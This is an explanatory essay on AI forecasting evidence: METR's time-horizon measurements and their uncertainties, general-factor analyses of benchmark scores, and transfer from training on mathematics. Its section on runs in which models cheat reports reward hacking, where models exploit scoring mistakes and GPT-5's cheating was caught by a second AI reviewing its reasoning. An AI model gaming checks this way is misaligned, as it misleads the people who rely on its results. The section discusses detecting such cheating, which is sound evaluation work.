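Part of the difference between the old and new figures comes from METR's choice of tasks. When METR revised the collection, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend line steeper. METR acknowledges that it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks and that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But the revision can't account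 for all of the acceleration, because growth had also sped up on the old tasks, where the doubling time since 2024 was little more than half the long-run figure.

*METR Time Horizons*, a short-timeline reading of the new figures, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and took this to suggest a median of three years until AGI. It predicted that the pace would drop back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of AI companies' computing budgets.

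METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks that require judgement, on which the models did worse (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, task length is again growing about tenfold per year, so the expected slowdown had not arrived.

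The two November figures fit together reasonably well. METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, eleven months before the update. Starting from the model's later figure of 320 minutes, a horizon that doubled every 3.6 months over those eleven months would have reached about 44 hours, roughly a working week, while one that doubled every seven months would have reached only 16 hours. But if Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the top of its error range, even the slower trend would have reached 36 hours. The week-long tasks are therefore better evidence that horizons are now long than that the faster doubling time is correct.

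The result came earlier than some forecasters had expected. Lee's extrapolation had put week-long tasks in 2027. A working week is also well above the 24 hours that Cotra first predicted for the end of 2026, though below the more than 100 hours she guessed in March.

### Why forecasters value the measure

A time horizon is easy to interpret because most people can picture a job that takes a colleague an afternoon. Few could say what a model that scores 86% on MMLU is good for. The Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many more benchmarks, but its units have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a tradeoff of combining so many tests.

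Task length can also, in principle, keep growing for as long as METR can find harder tasks. A percentage score can't exceed 100, and models reached the practical limit of MMLU within about five years. Because task length has no fixed maximum, the same chart can show GPT-2 at two seconds and GPT-6 Astra at a working week.

Long tasks also test whether a model can string many actions together, which exam questions mostly don't. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with this than with the knowledge or skill for any single step. This could explain why models with excellent exam scores failed at fairly simple office work such as remote executive assistance. METR also found that the time people needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The method depends on this relationship, because there would have been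 no sensible curve to fit if models had failed as often at five-minute tasks as at five-hour ones.

Forecasters like this measure mainly because a longer horizon has a fairly direct economic meaning. Companies organise work into tasks and projects that last days, weeks or months, so an AI that could do month-long software projects would matter in a way that ten more points on an exam might not.

Measured task lengths can also contradict forecasters' expectations. In early 2025, Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought there were good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 then came out with a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with a doubling time of around 135 days instead of 210, but hadn't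 included any very large jump.

The chart also became well known outside forecasting. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip describes it as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped spur calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### How well METR knows the human times

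The task lengths are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take at least 8 hours, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. Paying several specialists to spend days on the same problem is expensive, and some of them fail. Across the whole collection, 29% of the task lengths don't come from valid human timings.

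*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, giving a range of 2.3 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.5.

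The doubling time is more reliable because it doesn't change if every task length is wrong by the same factor. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon is also twice as long, and the chart moves up without becoming steeper. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, who finished them unusually quickly, the longest tasks would look shorter than they would be for an ordinary expert, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. ErnestScribbler considers this the only bias that could change the doubling time and can't be tested with the public data, and has asked METR for the data needed.

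METR points to a bias in the other direction. Its contractors lack the background that a professional in the same job would have, so its times are probably too long for a professional. Neither of the two known biases gives much reason to doubt that horizons have grown quickly.

### When models outgrow the tasks

METR can estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time only if the model fails enough of the tasks. By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that models failed. Most tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less, and the *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that METR had to build much longer ones. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

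A shortage of long tasks makes the horizon estimate less certain. As a rough calculation, if a model solves about half of 31 long tasks, chance alone makes that success rate uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way. With a β of 0.6, that corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 in the horizon. METR's actual error range for Opus 4.5 was about as wide, with an upper end 2.3 times the central estimate. On the old collection, which had 14 long tasks, the upper end was 4.4 times the central estimate.

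A model that solves most of the longest tasks is even harder to measure, because the task length at which it would succeed 50% of the time is longer than any task in the collection. The estimate then depends on extending the curve past the available data, where a few results can move it a long way. That is why error ranges for the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, extend much further upwards than downwards. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.6 reliably solved only four of the long tasks that it solved at least once.

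The longer tasks in the November 2026 update ease this problem for now. But timing people on longer tasks costs more, so METR will probably depend even more on estimated lengths as the horizon grows. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their full title that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

### Runs in which models cheat

A model can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happens often enough to affect the measure. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), a second AI reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning during METR's pre-release evaluation and detected many cases of cheating.

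METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs in which a model may have cheated. Several people then review these runs and decide whether to change the score. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR also removed or rewrote tasks that were easy to cheat on.

Even a modest amount of undetected cheating would inflate a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model appears to pass half of all 4-hour tasks, but a tenth of those passes are cheats. Its real success rate is then 45%. With a β of 0.6, its horizon falls by a fifth, from 4 hours to about 3 hours 10 minutes. If newer models also cheat more, or in ways that are harder to detect, part of the measured growth in horizon comes from cheating.

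Strict scoring can create the opposite error. When METR counts a cheating run as a failure, the horizon comes out too low if the model could have done the task honestly. The score then accurately records the model's behavior but understates its capability, which is what forecasters want to know. Neither error is likely to be large enough to explain a rise from four minutes to a working week, but cheating could easily change which of two models with similar horizons ranks higher.

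### Whether the growth is exponential

METR draws the trend as an exponential, which means that the horizon doubles in equal periods. Critics often reply that growth in the real world follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and later levels off. (METR also uses an S-shaped curve to relate one model's success to task length, but that is a separate matter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* applies the same method to mathematical puzzles, and *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) treats the curve as a convenient summary, not a description of how reasoning breaks down.)

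METR compared an exponential with a straight line and with a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. For models from 2019 to March 2025, the exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects the sigmoid, a curve that levels off at a ceiling, because there is no visible slowdown in the data so far. The early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential, so fitting one to that part alone can give very different ceilings after tiny changes in the data.

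That is a good argument against publishing a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists. On a standard sigmoid, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. Suppose the ceiling were 800 hours, or twenty working weeks. At a horizon of 40 hours, growth would be only 5% slower than at the start, and the doubling time would have lengthened from 3.6 months to 3.8. METR's error ranges are far too wide to reveal such a small change. The lack of a visible slowdown therefore rules out a ceiling close to the present horizon, but not one at several months of work.

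Nguyen and Fithian list several critiques, including Jonas Moss's February 2026 argument that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories. They don't dispute the exponential growth. They point out that METR's statistical model estimates each horizon from an AI model's successes and failures, without using release dates, so the exponential is a pattern in the results and not an assumption METR built in. But the pattern describes the past, and forecasters need separate reasons to expect it to continue, such as growing budgets for computing power.

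There is also disagreement about whether the growth is faster than exponential, since the doubling time has shortened. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can use automatic checks in training. It warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks without such checks.

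### Whether every doubling is the same amount of progress

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. If that were true, a rise from 3 minutes to 30 would represent as much progress as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the logarithm of human time in the formula with a flexible curve *f*, which can be steep in some places and flat in others as long as it never goes down:

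log(P/(1 − P)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*)

Here α is the ability of a particular model, while β and *f* are the same for all models. The function *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. A fuller version also allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length and for similarities between related tasks.

The curve was close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly more difficult for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both look the same on METR's chart.

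Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise. They fitted it to four fifths of the task families and used it to predict results on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had predicted every family. Their estimates did better than a straight-line version on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons were outside METR's original error ranges. For the strongest models, the different methods gave almost the same curves.

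The reanalysis mainly changes the estimate of earlier progress. Models barely improved as the horizon went from 4 minutes to 15, so METR's chart, which shows it nearly quadrupling, overstates progress in that stretch. The horizons of recent models and the overall pattern hardly change. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimate of each model's ability (α), rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. METR's numbers may therefore be a better measure of general skill at its software tasks than of the exact task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

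This partly answers Lewis. The ability estimates come from how models do on the whole collection of tasks, and they rise about as steadily as METR's horizons. But they still measure ability only at METR's tasks, on a scale that the statistical model defines, and a different collection could change that scale. Expressing the estimates in human time makes them easier to interpret, though it doesn't guarantee that equal steps represent equal progress.

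Each extension of the chart to longer tasks raises the same question. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than 30 hours should follow the line that fits shorter ones. If difficulty for AI hardly rises between a week and a month of human work, just as it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could level off while the models keep improving.

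## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

When forecasters generalize from METR's software tasks to law, medicine or management, they rely on the claim that abilities rise together. Their main evidence is that models that outperform others on one benchmark tend to outperform them on nearly all the rest.

Epoch AI ranked models on each of 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, had a median of 0.79, and pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics, had a median of 0.68. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

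Because scores on different benchmarks rise together, many of them are predictable from others. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a program that takes a model's results on five benchmarks and estimates its results on the others, with a median error of 3.9 points. In a separate test on hidden scores, the program put two models in the right order 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

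### How to extract a general factor

People's test scores show the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) recounts how Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. Statisticians summarise such a pattern with a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between test-takers. The invented scores below show how to calculate one.

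| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 65 | −2.1 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 60 | −1.2 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 70 | −0.4 |
| D | 50 | 40 | 80 | 1.6 |
| E | 60 | 50 | 75 | 2.1 |

The law scores are higher than the others and closer together. Subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing the results by the test's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, puts all three tests on a common scale. Each test then has a variance of 1, for a total variance of 3. The correlations are 0.9 between mathematics and coding, 0.8 between mathematics and law, and 0.6 between coding and law.

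The next step, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always make the sum vary more. Here the weights are about 0.62 for mathematics, 0.57 for coding and 0.54 for law, and the sum is the general score in the last column. Its variance is 2.54, or 85% of the total variance of the three scores. If the three tests had been unrelated, no weighted sum could have accounted for more than 33%.

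The other 15% consists of differences that the general score misses. Model D, for example, is better than E at law but worse at everything else.

Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variance peculiar to one test, such as the effect of an odd answer format, and divides up only the variance that the tests share. Its percentages therefore aren't comparable with percentages of the total variance. With either method, researchers must also decide how many dimensions are real. They usually keep a dimension only if it is larger than nearly all of those found in random tables of the same size.

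### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The invented table has no gaps, but real ones do, because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by fitting one equation to whatever scores exist:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α determines how fast scores rise with capability, and is lower for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in METR's formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

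Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. The equation predicts a score of 50% for a model with an ECI of 145, 73% for one with 150 and 88% for one with 155. In results listed by Epoch AI, a version of GPT-5 mini with an ECI of about 142 scored 78% on a practice mathematics contest for schools and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. This suggests that the contest's difficulty is below 142 and FrontierMath's is above it.

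The method comes from educational testing. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. If an old model and a newer one both have scores on MMLU, and the newer one and the latest model both have scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the newer model's scores allow a comparison between the other two. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them.

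Epoch AI fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. The highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, while the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. When the index began, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, close to METR's own figure for models since 2023.

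The equation assumes a general capability, because it gives each model only one C. It would produce a number for every model even if coding and law were unrelated. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, write that one number can't really capture a model's capabilities and that they chose it for simplicity. A good fit to the data is evidence of generality, but the mere existence of the index is not. The equation accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

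Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google concentrated on different skills.

### One large dimension and a hint of a second

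In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a general score like the one in the invented table. Burnham estimated the many missing results from the five most similar models. This method could strengthen the pattern somewhat, because it assumes that models that score similarly on some tests would score similarly on others.

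The second component was only just larger than random data would produce. It was high for models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Burnham first described it in roughly those terms, then named it "Claudiness" after a colleague pointed out that it distinguished Claude models. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

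Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks, and worse on mathematics, than their overall index would predict. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These comparisons use separate indexes for software and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* scales both to rise at the pace of the general index, so the indexes can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level, but not whether mathematics has advanced faster than software.

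Other collections of tests also have one dominant dimension. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and found one general factor across ten benchmarks. In people, according to Krakauer, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, close to the half that Burnham found for AI. The data clearly contradict the extreme view, described in *AI Cartography* (2026) and implicit in many leaderboards, that each benchmark measures an unrelated ability.

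### What the factor might be measuring

It is harder to establish what the factor is. The issue is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, since they may want it to file their taxes, and not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark. A review of 445 benchmarks found that only about 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

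A general factor might reflect how new or how large the models are, as well as their general ability. Suppose that the average score in both mathematics and law rises from 30 to 50 to 70 over three successive years. Within each year, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 10, and scores in the two subjects are uncorrelated. The yearly averages have a variance of about 267 and the scores within a year have a variance of 100, so the correlation between mathematics and law across all three years is 267/367, or 0.73. Two abilities that are unrelated among models of the same age can therefore have a correlation as high as Epoch AI's median.

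Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own data. METR's results, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two models the same way.

### Adjusting for age and size

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) measured the effect of release dates on recent models. Zhu used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all models through the same tests, on the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks as of 6 July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear several times. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Only one dimension was larger than random data would produce. Zhu still extracted three factors to see how dominant the largest was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

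Zhu then used each model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, and repeated the analysis on the differences between actual and predicted scores. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point increase to a 32.7-point decrease, and when Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24.1 points. Even after the adjustment, only one dimension stood out from random data.

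The same study also has a more practical test of generality. Four of the benchmarks imitate economically useful work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of agents that use tools while dealing with a user. Zhu hid one of these at a time and predicted each configuration's score on it from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. A model's scores on a dozen other tests can therefore be used to predict its result on a new work-like benchmark quite well.

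However, a prediction based only on a model's release date and scale explained 46%. The eleven other benchmarks included the remaining three work-like ones, so the prediction didn't rely on academic questions alone. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a sharper test. The successful index was the average of the scores. The first factor explained only 11% on its own, so a large share of common variance evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions.

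Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size, using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. Before the adjustment, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between two tasks about looking up the properties of listed objects, and the lowest, 0.11, was between a sports task and a puzzle about who is lying. After Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's parameter count, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

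Krakauer's dataset is much smaller but includes a longer period. The table compares the three adjustments.

| Study | Models and tests | Measure | Before | After | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% | Release date |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% | Release date |
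| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 | Number of parameters |

The pattern weakens in each case but remains strong. Kearns goes further, arguing that the dominant factor is mostly a proxy for size. A standard factor analysis gave one factor with 72% of the common variance, while a model that included size gave two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But that model also replaced a straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped one. Kearns reports that the S-shaped version without size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so including size can't explain why the single dominant factor disappeared. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence that size matters.

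The adjusted figures don't give the true size of the general factor either. Newer models have better data and training methods, and larger ones can learn more, so both adjustments remove some correlation that reflects real ability along with the part that is coincidental. Zhu also removed the rise of many scores over time, which is the part that interests forecasters. The adjustments still matter because they show how much of the correlation could exist even if the abilities were unconnected, provided the same companies kept improving all of them.

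### Whether the factor is getting weaker

Krakauer argues that AI's general factor has already peaked. Among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance on five benchmarks. Among seven models from the following six months, it accounted for 77%. He thinks companies at first followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, then began to specialise, for example by training models particularly for code.

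Seven models per period is very few, and saturation is another possible explanation. Some of these tests were nearly saturated by 2024, which gives chance more influence on how the models rank and lowers correlations even if abilities are as closely connected as before. The share was only 64% for models after September 2024, but that figure comes from four models on four benchmarks. In every group big enough to check, Krakauer found no second dimension larger than random data would produce.

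Zhu's results from July 2026 also make a steady decline less likely. On twelve benchmarks, mostly newer and harder ones, the first component still accounted for 79% of the total variance. The tests and models are different, so the comparison isn't direct, but if the general factor had been breaking up since 2024, the change should have been easier to see by then.

### The deep world and the contingent world

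Burnham describes two possible worlds that would both produce a large general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. That ability is the only thing developers can improve, and improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and each takes its own work to improve. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for the work on all of them.

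Suppose a company's next model goes from 50% to 70% on both a mathematics benchmark and a law benchmark. In the deep world, its researchers found a better way to train the model's general ability. In the contingent world, one team collected mathematics problems while another hired lawyers to write practice cases, and each team gained 20 points on its own test. Both worlds produce the same scores, so we can't tell them apart using any correlation, component or index calculated from these scores alone.

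AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else, as one would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models learned only to predict internet text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks, which looks more like the deep world.

Some explanations fall between these two. Krakauer notes that psychologists still argue about whether the general factor in people causes the correlations between test scores or just summarizes them, and some of their theories produce a general factor without any single ability. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, each test draws on many small skills, and tests correlate because they share some of them. Suppose there are ten unrelated skills and each test depends equally on six of them, chosen at random. Two tests then share 3.6 skills on average, so their average correlation is 3.6/6, or 0.6. Another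 theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out separate but help each other develop, as reading helps a child learn history.

For forecasts, these explanations differ mainly in what they imply about tasks that nobody tests or trains for. Performance on those tasks improves along with the rest in the deep world, lags in the contingent world, and improves on the sampling theory to the extent that the tasks use the same small skills. Employers can usually rely on excellent exam results as a sign that someone will probably learn an unfamiliar job quickly, partly because nobody prepared that person separately for every exam. AI companies, however, can prepare their models separately for every benchmark.

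Burnham considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Stronger evidence might be that developers spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would be less necessary if general training were enough. But he adds that data bought for one industry might still improve other skills. *Leaderboard Incentives* points to another reason for developers to improve many scores separately, since rankings reward them for raising the particular scores that determine their rank.

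### How the choice of benchmarks affects the factor

The size of a general factor depends on which tests go into it, partly because the number of tests affects the calculation. If every pair among K benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)*r*)/K of the variance. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 60% for five benchmarks but 51% for forty. A large share in a small set of tests is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than it appears.

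The strength of the general factor depends on the kinds of test included. In Krakauer's data, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance on five benchmarks, but the figures for a set of six imply only 62%. The sixth was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, whose correlation with the programming test HumanEval was 0.04. Only nine models had scores on all six, so the change in models may explain part of the drop. Even so, a general factor that depends this much on one added test is a weak basis for claims about all intellectual work.

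Similar tests can also count several times over. Ho and colleagues note that splitting a benchmark into two equally difficult halves would effectively double its weight in their method without adding information. A skill covered by five benchmarks therefore influences the index more than a skill covered by one, however important each is at work. The researchers also think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

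Epoch AI tries to include benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used. Wide use is a sensible requirement because the method needs many models with scores on the same tests. But developers know the widely used tests and have reasons to do well on them. A skill that no company is trying to improve is less likely to have a popular benchmark, and so less likely to appear in the correlations. If those skills are lagging, the general factor looks more general than it is.

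### Evidence that goes beyond correlations

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models identical extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Without this training, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was a Kendall's tau of 0.52, which means they put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs, and a single factor dominated the results.

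This suggests that uneven preparation had made the general factor look weaker than it was. After all the models had been given the same practice, those that did best on one task also tended to do best on others. If they had differed only in which skills their developers had worked on, the shared practice should have left little consistent difference between them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found a similar effect with a different form of practice, though its example compares two mathematics tests. These results support the deep world, but the common cause could again be the models' size or the quality of their original training. And because every model practised every task, the experiment couldn't show whether practice on one task improves performance on another.

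*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compares models of the same size that differ only in their settings for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Scores on tests of chat quality still rose and fell together, but the correlations between pairs of other benchmarks ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so some settings improved one skill and made another worse. This doesn't refute the deep world, because all the models of a given size had the same abilities before DPO and the settings could only adjust them. But it shows that benchmarks don't rise together under every kind of change, even if they do when companies build better models.

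Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, making sure models haven't trained on it, and checking whether better models still score higher on it. A strong correlation with the general factor would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contains, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly get more attention, which would make surprising failures look more common than they are.

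Two newer tests come close to what he proposed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can learn from experience, and reported that models do poorly on it. Low scores alone don't rule out the deep world, because the general factor describes differences between models. If all models did badly but those with a higher ECI did less badly, the results would still fit the deep world.

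Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models adapted versions of three psychological tests, which involved completing patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens and working out a card-sorting rule that changed without warning. Scores correlated positively with the models' general capability, which favours the deep world. But they also reflected abilities that standard benchmarks miss, and models did much worse when the same kind of task was presented as an image. GPT-5's score on one box-searching task rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text was provided alongside the image. Ten models are too few to estimate how much of the variation the general factor explains.

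Short-timeline forecasts don't necessarily depend on the deep world. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to the number of skills companies can train into a model, so he expects AI to keep improving quite generally even in the contingent world. But in that world, companies would have to pay for each improvement separately, and progress would stay broad only while they had the money, computing power and training data for each new kind of work.

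## Whether training on some tasks improves others

Transfer occurs when training a model on some tasks improves it at others that the training didn't include. To measure it, researchers train a copy of a model on one subject, change nothing else, and test the original and the copy on other subjects. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the extra training caused the difference. A correlation between mathematics and law benchmarks can't establish transfer, because the same company may have worked on both subjects.

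Even then, a higher score may not reflect new ability. A base model, which has mostly learned to continue text, may reach the right answer but not state it in the form the scoring program accepts. Training on almost any automatically scored subject teaches it to finish with a clear answer, so its scores rise on other tests too. Evidence of transfer is more convincing if the model already gave answers in the right form before this training.

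Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that a program marks as correct.

### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems. The model also improved at programming, science and planning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same model and Google's Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 problems from the same source. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

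| Test | Qwen (Huan) | Qwen (Cheng, Huang) | Gemma (Cheng, Huang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
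| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

The planning scores show how easily one can overestimate transfer. In the 2025 experiment, mathematics training seemed to add 55 points to a starting score of 10.7%. In the 2026 experiment, the same model scored 54.3% before training, and training added only 12 points. The trained models had almost the same scores, so most of the larger gain probably came from how Huan's team ran the test. The gains in programming and science are more credible because both teams measured nearly the same starting scores. Huan's team got larger gains there, perhaps because its training worked better. Its model scored 55.7% on a hard mathematics contest, compared with 33.1% for the later model.

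Gemma gained only 2 points in mathematics, so it had little improvement to transfer to other tasks. But the two models' scores sometimes moved in opposite directions. On a test of using software tools, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

The training method matters too. Huan's team trained another copy of Qwen to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to the mathematics problems. Its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, and its score for spotting false statements fell to 2.3%. Imitation may do less harm when a model learns from its own solutions. *ROSS* (2026) reports that a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters improved on every programming and instruction test in the comparison after retraining on its own mathematics solutions. Retraining on code lowered the mathematics score by 1.8 points on one year's contest and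 raised it by 1.6 on the next.

### How training on one problem can affect another

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by the strategies a model chooses. Reinforcement learning makes it favour strategies that worked in training, and the preference carries over to problems that look similar to the model. For a single training problem *x* and a new problem *x′*, their result is

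π′(*z*|*x′*) ∝ π(*z*|*x′*) × [π′(*z*|*x*)/π(*z*|*x*)]^*c*

Here π(*z*|*x*) is the probability that the model chooses strategy *z* for problem *x* before training, π′ is the same probability after training, and *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model.

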